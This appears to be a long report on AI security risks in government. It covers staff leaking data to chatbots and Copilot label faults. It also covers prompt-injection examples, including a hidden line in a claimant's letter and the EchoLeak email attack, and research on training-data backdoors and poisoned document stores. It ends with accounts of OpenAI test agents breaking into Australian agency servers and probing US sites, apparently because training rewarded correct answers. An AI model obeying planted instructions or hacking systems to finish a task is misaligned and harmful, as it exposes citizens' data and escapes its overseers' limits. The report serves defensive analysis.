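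In March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded an Excel file to ChatGPT. The file had ten columns and more than 12,000 rows of data about people who had applied to a housing programme for flood victims. The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* reports that 2,031 people were affected. Their data included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information. The authority told the public about the breach more than six months after the upload and first estimated that it affected up to 3,000 people, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*.

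Investigators found no evidence that the data was online or that a third party had obtained it, and the authority considers the risk of misuse low. But searching the internet and the dark web can't show what the chatbot's provider has kept.

In summer 2025 a more senior official, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT, Politico reported in January 2026. He was acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks. None of the documents was classified. CISA's parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), blocked ChatGPT for most staff, but Gottumukkala had asked for an exception soon after arriving in May, according to TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026).

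Officials told Politico that security sensors raised several alerts in the first week of August alone. CISA's spokeswoman said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, with permission and "with DHS controls in place". These accounts conflict, unless the alerts came weeks after the uploads. DHS reviewed the possible damage, but neither its conclusions nor the number of documents uploaded is public. In February, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, requested the files and findings from CISA and asked whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents. Gottumukkala was no longer acting director by March, according to Nextgov's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026). He had faced several other controversies, so his departure isn't evidence of what the review found.

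### What the provider keeps

What happens to the text afterwards depends mainly on the type of account. This table combines OpenAI's current rules with the terms of a 2025 court order described in OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025):

| Account | Can OpenAI train on the text? | What happens when a user deletes a chat | Did the court order apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
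| Free, Plus or Pro | Yes, depending on the user's settings | Normally erased within 30 days | Yes |
| Business (called Team in 2025) | Not by default | Normally erased within 30 days | Yes |
| Enterprise | Not by default | Normally erased within 30 days | No |
| API with zero data retention | Not by default | Nothing to delete, because OpenAI doesn't store the text | No |

Models sometimes reproduce passages from the files they were trained on, although training doesn't put those files in a database that other users can search. Removing one document from a finished model is very hard. OpenAI also lets a limited number of staff and contractors read users' content for certain purposes, such as investigating abuse or, unless the user has opted out, improving its models. On its privacy page, OpenAI advises people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed or used.

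ChatGPT chats stay in an account until the user deletes them, unless an organisation's retention policy removes them sooner. Deleting a chat doesn't delete files that the user saved separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. An employee who deletes a chat to get rid of an uploaded spreadsheet could still leave the file in storage.

For part of 2025, a court order in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit made OpenAI keep deleted chats from the accounts marked "yes" in the table. The order ended on 26 September, but OpenAI said in October that it would keep storing some data from April to September, with access limited to a small legal and security team. Both accounts of when the CISA uploads happened place them within those months. If Gottumukkala used an ordinary account, deleting the documents promptly may not have erased them.

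Police and courts can also demand stored text. OpenAI received 75 government requests for users' content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. It received 146 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. These numbers are small for a service with more than 800 million users. People involved in civil lawsuits can demand data too, and OpenAI (2026) promises to notify the user first where it can. If an employee used a personal account, however, that notice would go to the employee, and the department whose text was demanded might never learn of it.

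In January 2026, a federal court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified chat logs in copyright litigation, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Removing identities protects the person who typed a prompt better than it protects their department, because a pasted contract may still show what the department is buying and at what price. It isn't known whether the sample contains any government text.

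### Files that nobody meant to share

An approved AI assistant can expose files to the wrong staff without sending anything outside the department. Suppose a manager shares a folder with the whole department so that one colleague can open it, and later adds a list of planned redundancies. Nobody finds the list for years because nobody knows where to look. The department then introduces an assistant that searches every file an employee's account can open. When an employee asks about plans for their office, the assistant quotes the list.

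An AI assistant can expose files even when it follows permissions exactly. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows users only data that they already have permission to view, according to NHSmail's *M365 Copilot Admin FAQs*, guidance for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The guidance makes each organisation responsible for setting those permissions correctly. No government appears to have published a confirmed case of this kind that gives the number of files exposed. Such cases would be hard to count, because the access log would show only an authorised user opening a permitted file.

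Repairing permissions before the rollout deals with the cause, but it is slow. If a department has 100,000 shared folders and each takes two minutes to check, the job takes about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years for one person. The department could start with folders that are open to everyone and hide its most sensitive sites from the assistant in the meantime. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery can hide sites from Copilot, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains. This doesn't correct the sites' permissions, however, so an employee with a link could still open the files.

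### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

Even with perfect permissions, someone can uncover a secret by combining facts that are harmless on their own, which is known as the mosaic effect. Suppose a police force hides a witness in a rented flat. The finance system lists the address among hundreds of other rentals. A maintenance contract shows that one flat in the district needed cameras and a stronger door, and a travel file shows two officers claiming mileage there every night. None of these records mentions a witness, and many employees may have good reason to open each one, but someone who combines them could identify the flat.

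American classification rules recognise this danger. Officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something sensitive that no single item reveals.

Before AI assistants, a person had to suspect a connection and then search several systems to confirm it. An assistant that searches across departments might make the connection while answering an innocent question about why property costs rose. Permission checks don't prevent this, because the assistant checks each file separately and each one passes on its own. Labels may not help either. If the software gives an answer the strictest label among its sources, an answer drawn from unlabeled files will also be unlabeled. Similarly, an assistant on GenAI.mil could use only files allowed at its Impact Level and still produce an answer that belongs on a classified network.

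Staff can't review every possible combination of databases in advance. Five databases form ten pairs, but 50 form 1,225, not counting groups of three or more. A more practical safeguard is least privilege, which here means letting each assistant search only the collections that a particular job needs. A department can also keep a few subjects, such as witness protection, out of shared search. These limits reduce the assistant's ability to find connections between departments, which is often the reason for buying one, for example to detect fraud.

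### Confidentiality labels that Copilot ignored

Microsoft lets organisations label emails and documents "Confidential" and set a rule that stops Copilot from processing them. In early 2026 the rule failed in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, so Copilot Chat could summarise labelled emails there. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft's service notice is dated 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. UNB's *Microsoft admits Copilot error exposed some confidential emails* reports that the notice appeared on a support dashboard for NHS England staff.

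Microsoft told ITPro that the Copilot fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is plausible because users had written the affected messages themselves, and no harm has come to light. But an organisation may use the rule to keep certain text away from AI even when the reader is entitled to see it, and the rule failed to do that. A summary can also reach more people than the original if someone pastes it into an unlabelled document. According to TechInformed, the public notices don't state how many customers or emails the fault affected, or when it began.

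An agency can test for this kind of fault itself. A writer at Office 365 for IT Pros sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. By then Microsoft had fixed the fault, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents. An agency could keep a dummy message like this in every type of folder, since testing only the inbox would have missed the fault, and repeat the question after each update.

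### Conversations as a new archive

Staff conversations with a chatbot form a new collection of sensitive text. One employee's chat history may contain extracts from dozens of files, along with explanations of why they matter, so an intruder could find it more convenient than the files themselves.

Two public broadcasters in Washington state asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT conversations and received thousands of pages (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). Most were mundane, but one official had pasted in an email from a pensioner who couldn't afford his utility bills. The cities blacked out some passages before releasing the logs, including details of an active police investigation and sensitive computer code for tracking homeless encampments, but staff had already sent this material to OpenAI. The reporting doesn't identify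 anyone harmed as a result.

*GovChat*, a research collection obtained through similar requests, contains 3,216 conversations from 15 state and local jurisdictions between 2023 and 2026. About 16 per cent concern contracting, where a leaked draft could give one bidder an advantage.

Whether the public can obtain such logs depends on local law. In Britain, prompts that staff write for work fall under freedom of information law, and an authority must search an AI tool that stores relevant conversations, according to *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the ICO, the information regulator. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that a February 2026 ruling by the state's open records agency will probably keep many employees' chats private. Logs that are exempt from disclosure could still be stolen.

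### Do bans push staff to private accounts?

Bans don't stop all use of AI tools. In New South Wales, the authority hadn't approved ChatGPT, but its systems let a worker upload the spreadsheet. CISA had a technical block, but the person in charge asked for access and got it. According to the Dutch trade publication Security Management, the Dutch regulator has found that staff often use chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules.

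It is much less certain that bans *cause* people to switch to private accounts. ITPro cites a Netskope report that found almost a third of workers used AI covertly. Netskope sells security software, and the figure doesn't show how many of these workers would have used an approved tool if they'd had one. Private use also happens without a ban. The mayor of Bellingham, Washington, encouraged staff to use AI and used ChatGPT herself without logging in, so the city had no record of those chats.

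A ban with no alternative will probably lead some staff to use AI tools where their employer can't detect it, but nobody has measured how much. A proper test would compare similar offices before and after a ban and include use on personal phones, which employers can't monitor through their networks. None of the evidence here comes from such a test.

### Approved tools, filters and shorter retention

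Approved tools let staff do the same work more safely. DHS's own chatbot, DHSChat, keeps what users type inside federal networks. The city of Everett, Washington, now tells staff to use Copilot and apply for an exemption if they want to use ChatGPT.

Some approved tools can't be used for the documents that staff most need help with. University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Copilot Chat launches* recommends Copilot for its security but forbids staff to enter patient or confidential information. The US National Archives and Records Administration also bars its approved assistant from handling sensitive data, even though the assistant is inside the agency's security boundary (NARA, 2025). These rules limit the damage if the tool fails. But an employee who wants help with a confidential 80-page report still can't use the approved tool, and a public chatbot is still easy to open.

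Filters on outgoing text can catch some of these uploads by checking for confidentiality labels, known formats such as passport numbers, or unusually large files. The New South Wales spreadsheet contained no passport, driving licence, Medicare or tax file numbers, so a filter that checked only for those would have let it through. A limit on the number of rows would have stopped it. The authority has since added controls that block uploads of personal information to AI tools and restricted manual downloads from its grants system, which makes such a spreadsheet harder to create.

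A filter also has to block the upload, because an alert afterwards can't bring the text back. At CISA, the sensors raised alerts, but the documents still reached ChatGPT. However, if a filter blocks too many harmless uploads, staff will soon learn to look for a way round it. Suppose staff make 10,000 uploads a week, 20 of which contain protected text. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest will stop 18 leaks and about 200 harmless uploads, or about 11 false alarms for every real one.

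Keeping AI logs only briefly reduces what a thief or a court can obtain, but officials may need those logs as evidence. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, lets agencies destroy some AI records as soon as they no longer need them. But prompts that staff save in an agency system and use for official business will probably count as federal records, and agencies must keep some of them for longer. Deleting logs quickly can also hide mistakes. Under a 30-day limit, West Midlands Police would have deleted the Copilot query behind its invented football match about seven weeks before the force admitted to using AI.

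An agency can reduce this conflict by setting different retention limits for the supplier and for itself. The supplier can run the model under a zero-retention contract, while the agency keeps its own log for a fixed period and restricts who can search it. The NHS, for example, keeps Copilot conversations for 180 days in a hidden mailbox folder that investigators can search. Before the log expires, staff should move to the case file anything that influenced a decision.

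## Can outsiders mislead a department's own AI system?

An outsider may be able to mislead a department's AI system just by writing to the department. Outsiders can plant instructions in a letter, email or web page (prompt injection) or tamper with the data that a model learns from or consults (data poisoning). These attacks can work even when staff follow every rule, unlike leaks through public chatbots, which usually start with a mistake by staff.

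### Instructions and data in one stream

When a caseworker asks an AI benefits assistant to summarise a claimant's letter, the model receives the developer's instructions, the caseworker's request and the letter as one continuous stream of text. Developers can put markers around the letter and train the model to treat everything inside them as information, not as instructions. This makes mistakes less likely but does not rule them out, because the markers are also text in that stream.

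Honest letters also contain requests, which makes the problem harder. For example, a claimant may ask the department to use the rent in this letter instead of the figure from March, and the summary should reflect that. Another letter may include a line in type too faint for a person to notice, asking for the summary to describe the claimant's income as already verified. Both are polite requests about how to handle a claim, and the model must use only the wording and context to decide which to follow. If it follows the hidden line, the caseworker sees an otherwise tidy summary with one false statement and may skip the income check.

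No data has leaked in this example. For a leak, the assistant needs access to private data, exposure to text from outside, and a way to send data out, all at the same time:

| What the assistant does | Private data | Outside text | Way out | What a planted instruction could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the public's questions from published rules | No | Yes | Yes | A wrong answer |
| Summarises letters on a caseworker's screen | Yes | Yes | No | A wrong summary |
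| Sends payment notices based on records that outsiders can't edit | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing, because it never reaches the model |
| Reads letters, searches case files and sends replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | A reply containing another claimant's details |

The way out for data is the easiest of these to overlook, because software sends data when it opens a link or loads a picture from the web, as well as when it sends an email.

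### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let outsiders obtain an organisation's private data, and reported it to Microsoft. They called it EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email as background, text planted in the email could make Copilot include private data in its answer, in a form that left the organisation as soon as the answer appeared on screen.

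Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past three separate safeguards, including a filter Microsoft had built to detect planted instructions. Copilot could read the employee's mail and files, and anyone could send the employee an email. Copilot couldn't send emails itself, so a department that had listed its powers might have concluded that it had no way to send data outside.

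Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. For about four months before that, they had been using a product with a serious flaw that they didn't know about and couldn't have repaired. Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working product, but it was a demonstration by researchers, and there is no evidence that anyone used it to steal data.

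### How often do attacks succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents running on 13 models. About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attacker had to make the model take a specific harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the reply. In one, the attacker had to get an assistant checking for urgent emails to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, an attack that can do harm without any data leaving the organisation.

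Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. But a real attacker can keep trying, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If each attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

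Some tests therefore measure how often at least one of several attempts succeeds:

| Model | Attempts | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
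| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |

The Opus 4.6 results (February 2026) come from VentureBeat, those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those for the GPT models from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Each company cut its rate by about two-thirds from one model to the next, but the table can't show whose models are safest because Anthropic and OpenAI used different sets of attacks. Astra's 8.5 per cent covers 15 attempts per scenario, so it isn't comparable with Gemini's 8.5 per cent in the contest, which is a rate per attempt.

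The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. It must also have resisted every attempt in some scenarios where it was operating a screen, because if every attempt had the same 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded in each scenario. A department can't infer its own risk from a published average, so it needs to test the assistant with the tools and documents it will use.

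A developer's own tests can also give better results than outside tests. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of OpenAI's own automated attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. Failures fell 18-fold on this test, compared with threefold on the outside test, which the security firm Gray Swan supplied. OpenAI had used the same kind of automated attacker to train Astra, so the outside result is probably the better guide.

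Opus 5 did better, resisting every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to about 2 per cent of similar ones could still be vulnerable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 5.5, reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test, but also that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. By contrast, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticises Anthropic for disclosing this under a reassuring headline.

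### Can developers remove the flaw?

Outsiders can mislead an AI system by placing instructions in text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the problem with an older flaw in websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation. David C concludes that prompt injection may well never have an equally complete fix, and that a language model may be the wrong choice where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

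The companies building defences don't claim to have removed the flaw either. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The companies argue that attacks can become rare enough for people to give agents valuable work. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), described Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

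The two positions are compatible, because one is about how often attacks succeed and the other is about whether anyone can guarantee that they won't. A low success rate may be good enough for an assistant that drafts replies to routine letters, but it is much less reassuring for one that can search a list of police informants, since an attacker can choose the target, change the wording and try again. Tests based on known attacks also can't measure how a model would respond to a method nobody has tried yet.

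### Poisoned training data

Someone who poisons a model's training data usually wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a certain trigger phrase. The model behaves normally otherwise, so an agency that retested it on solved cases after an update would probably miss the backdoor.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model means a very large amount of text. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

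The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models produced gibberish after the trigger but otherwise wrote normally. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents, few enough for one person to write, made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text of a 13-billion-parameter model. Reaching 0.1 per cent, a share used in earlier work, would have taken about 155,000 documents of that length.

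These results fall well short of demonstrating an attack on a government system. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours, and gibberish is easy to notice. The largest model tested is small compared with those governments rent. An attacker would also have to get the documents into a developer's training data and past its filters. Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor, as it did in a related experiment where the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

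A department may be more exposed if it fine-tunes a model, which means giving a finished model extra training for a particular job. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. If a department fine-tunes a model on its past correspondence, outsiders will have written some of the training text. The department could train only on its staff's replies, though these may quote the letters they answer.

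### Poisoned document stores

Many assistants search a store of documents before they answer. The search picks the passages that best match the question and adds them to the model's context window. Anyone who can add or edit a document in the store can therefore mislead the assistant without changing the model, and a single document may be enough if the search ranks it first.

Suppose an intruder uses a contractor's account to add a page to a benefits department's guidance, giving a savings limit £2,000 below the real one. Caseworkers who ask the assistant about savings may get the wrong limit, with a link to what looks like official guidance. A filter for planted instructions would miss the page, because it contains only a false fact. The link could make caseworkers more likely to accept the wrong limit, judging by the doctors who gave up correct diagnoses when a source seemed to support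 the AI's wrong answer.

A poisoned store is easier to repair than a poisoned model because staff can delete the page and update the search index. They would still have to find the claims the page had affected, which requires a log of the documents the assistant used for each answer.

### What the defences achieve and what they cost

David C recommends that designers concentrate on ordinary software that limits what the AI system can do, because they can't count on keeping all malicious text away from it. Least privilege is the simplest limit. An assistant that can open only the claim on the caseworker's screen can leak one household's data, while one that can search 50,000 claims could leak far more. The attack is just as likely to succeed, but it does less damage. The drawback is that the restricted assistant can't detect that six claimants share a bank account.

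A department can also remove one of the three conditions for a leak. An AI assistant for benefits cases has to read letters and case files, so the condition to remove is usually its ability to send data out. The assistant would draft a reply, the caseworker would send it, and the software would not load any external content when it displayed the draft. This is less convenient for staff, and a planted instruction could still distort the draft.

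Under a more flexible rule, which David C takes from a discussion between two developers, a model reading someone's text would have no more access than that person has. It couldn't open case files while reading a stranger's email, for example. It would have to clear the email from its context before getting its access back, because any text planted in it would otherwise still be there.

Separating the part that plans from the part that reads offers stronger protection. In the benefits example, it could work like this:

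1. A planning model sees only the caseworker's request. It writes a fixed list of steps, such as finding the rent in the letter, comparing it with the record and showing the difference.
2. A second model reads the letter but has no tools. It can return only a number for the rent.
3. Ordinary software checks that the answer is a number within a plausible range, then carries out the remaining steps.

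A planted instruction could still produce a wrong rent, but it couldn't add a step that sends a file to someone. The protection would weaken if the reading model could pass free text back to the planner, because that text might contain the instruction. According to David C, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published one of the first major designs for limiting prompt injection, in 2025. The two-part design becomes less useful when a letter contains something nobody planned for, such as news that the claimant is in hospital. If one letter in ten did, a department that receives 10,000 letters a month would have to return 1,000 of them to staff.

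Human approval of outgoing actions has a measured benefit, though not against planted instructions. OpenAI tested a policy that tells the model when to ask the user first, for example before a purchase. The tests simulated office work with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. The table gives the share of runs with an unwanted outcome:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with it | GPT-6 Astra, without the policy | GPT-6 Astra, with it |
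|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a lot and the newer one only a little, and it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks at all. It also relies on the model to decide when to ask, and a planted instruction could affect that decision. Software that holds every outgoing message until a person approves it would avoid this weakness, but approving 1,000 messages a day at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. Reviewers may also stop looking closely if almost every message is harmless. The approval screen should at least show the recipient and attachments taken from the message itself, because a misled model may describe the message falsely.

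Filters take less of the staff's time. Anthropic reports that in its browser tests, an automated attacker that adapted its attempts succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 per cent with the company's older safeguards and 1.4 per cent with its improved ones. A filter is worth having as an extra layer, but EchoLeak shows why it shouldn't be the only protection. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. He also recommends investigating an assistant's failed actions, which may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

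A department can guard against a poisoned store by checking where its data came from. It would record who wrote, added and approved each document, and let the assistant treat only approved documents as official guidance. Letters and emails would go into a separate collection. Reddy and Gujral propose using similar records of origin to control what an assistant may access. Approval takes time, however, and the assistant will keep giving the old rule until the new one is approved. These checks also can't catch a false statement by someone authorised to write guidance.

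### How Irish officials rank the risks

The *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre examines the dangers of AI in the country's public bodies. It lists prompt injection and data poisoning among the main threats but doesn't formally rank them. The nearest thing to a ranking is a survey of how worried officials were. Only 12 of the 77 people invited replied, from eight departments and four agencies.

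| Risk | "Very concerned", out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Staff using unapproved AI tools | 7 |
| Weaknesses at AI suppliers | 6 |
| Data leaking through AI use | 5 |
| Model poisoning | 2 |
| Prompt injection, or persuading a model to break its own rules | 1 |

Another nine were somewhat concerned about prompt injection. Ranking it below other concerns may be sensible for now, because outsiders have few ways to mislead the system if staff mostly use a chatbot that can't read incoming mail or take actions. In half of the organisations, only some staff had access to cloud-based language models.

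That could soon change, because almost 60 per cent of those who replied planned to pilot new AI tools within a year, and a significant number were considering agents. NCSC-IE advises organisations exploring agents to prioritise their security, because agents often have privileged access to live systems. It also found that few organisations had any monitoring designed for AI. A department should therefore reassess prompt injection before it connects an assistant to incoming mail or the web, without waiting for its next annual review.

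## What happens when AI agents from outside enter government systems?

An outside AI agent can enter a government system even if the department uses no AI itself. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing got into an Australian health statistics website while trying to answer a research question. Nobody had told it to hack anything, and there is no sign of a prompt injection. Criminals and foreign governments also send agents into government systems.

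### A question about skin medicines

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI had asked the agent how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The agent ran on an internal test model that lacked the safety measures of OpenAI's public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, it moved on to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where Services Australia publishes figures about the national health insurance scheme.

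This sequence comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Some reports give the date as 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in California.

The agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and written a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or login credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

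The accounts conflict on whether the agent took login credentials. Stanciuc, reporting on OpenAI's public apology of 28 September, writes that it did. OpenAI may have found more in the 18 days after its email, or the article may have confused two incidents, since agents used credentials at another Australian agency.

The hacked Medicare portal publishes statistics rather than medical files. The breach was still serious, because an outsider who can run commands and write files on a server may also be able to change what it publishes. Nobody has reported altered figures.

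### Ninety-two days to reach the Prime Minister's office

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
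| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese's announcement, made in New York, reaches Australia | 97 |

The two steps involving the Signals Directorate and the request for details come from the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The rest of the sequence comes mainly from the released documents.

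OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to notice the breach and then at least 29 more to report it. The company says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, but its email had only five paragraphs. During those 29 days, OpenAI knew about a hole in a government server but Services Australia apparently did not, and anyone else who found the hole could have used it.

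OpenAI had some reason to choose that address, since Services Australia had set up the inbox to receive reports of security flaws. But such an inbox is meant for outsiders who have found a weakness, not for a company whose own model has already exploited one. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, although Services Australia had a security centre that worked around the clock. Routing the inbox to that centre could have saved about a day and a half.

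### Three more agencies

OpenAI's models had reached four Australian agencies in all. Stanciuc gives the details:

| Agency | What the agents did | What they obtained | When OpenAI told the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Exploited a flaw in the statistics portal | Program files and settings | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used a key left in the open | Survey totals | 10 September |
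| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used login details embedded in a public crime map | System settings and logs | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried to bypass access controls | Apparently only public data | 24 September |

OpenAI said the agents took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four agencies. It did not notify the last one until the day Australia's Prime Minister announced the Medicare breach.

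Outside researchers had been finding traces of the same activity. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the research lab Transluce, describes attempts to hack the health and welfare institute on 20 and 21 June. According to the released documents, an attempt there failed before the Medicare breach, so agents probably tried the institute more than once. The researchers saw no successful break-in, but they worked from a web security service's public records, which are incomplete and can't rule one out.

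### What the agents reached in the United States

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used American government websites in unexpected ways. They had collected public data from the Census Bureau and from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to SEC systems, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

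According to a second Transluce report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website on 17 June, including a crude hacking attempt that failed. They seem to have been trying to work out which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reporting race-related bullying, a question from a public test of web search. The department said it had seen no effect on its services. Spread over a full day, 200,000 requests come to little more than two a second, though that could still slow a small agency's website.

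More than 10,000 of those requests carried a tag that began with "oai". This suggests they came from OpenAI, and the timing and methods fit other activity that the company has confirmed, but a tag doesn't prove who sent a request. At Canada's national library and archives, 13 of 899 requests looked like failed attacks, but Cable and colleagues are more cautious here and don't confidently attribute those to OpenAI. They also found agents using aggressive methods short of hacking to probe sites of the White House, several federal departments and five states. They didn't find any case in this data of an agent reaching non-public information.

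Some headlines went further than the evidence. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) uses "infiltrated", which normally means getting past a barrier, but OpenAI described only the collection of public data. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) is more accurate, although it states as fact that OpenAI's agents made the Education Department attempt.

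Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the security start-up Asymmetric Security found OpenAI's agents had taken data from 55 websites between March and 20 September, including the FBI's crime data explorer. Most of the data was public, but the agents had also tried to create accounts and find exposed configuration files. Asymmetric Security sells investigations of this kind and so benefits from alarming findings, but these broadly agree with Transluce's.

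### Why would a search for statistics turn into a break-in?

Training can reward a break-in without anyone intending it. Developers often give an agent questions with known answers and reward it for each correct one. Suppose ten of 100 answers are behind some kind of block. An agent that stops at every block can get at most 90 right, while one that gets past three of them can get 93. If the grader checks only the final answers, training will strengthen whatever behaviour produced the extra three.

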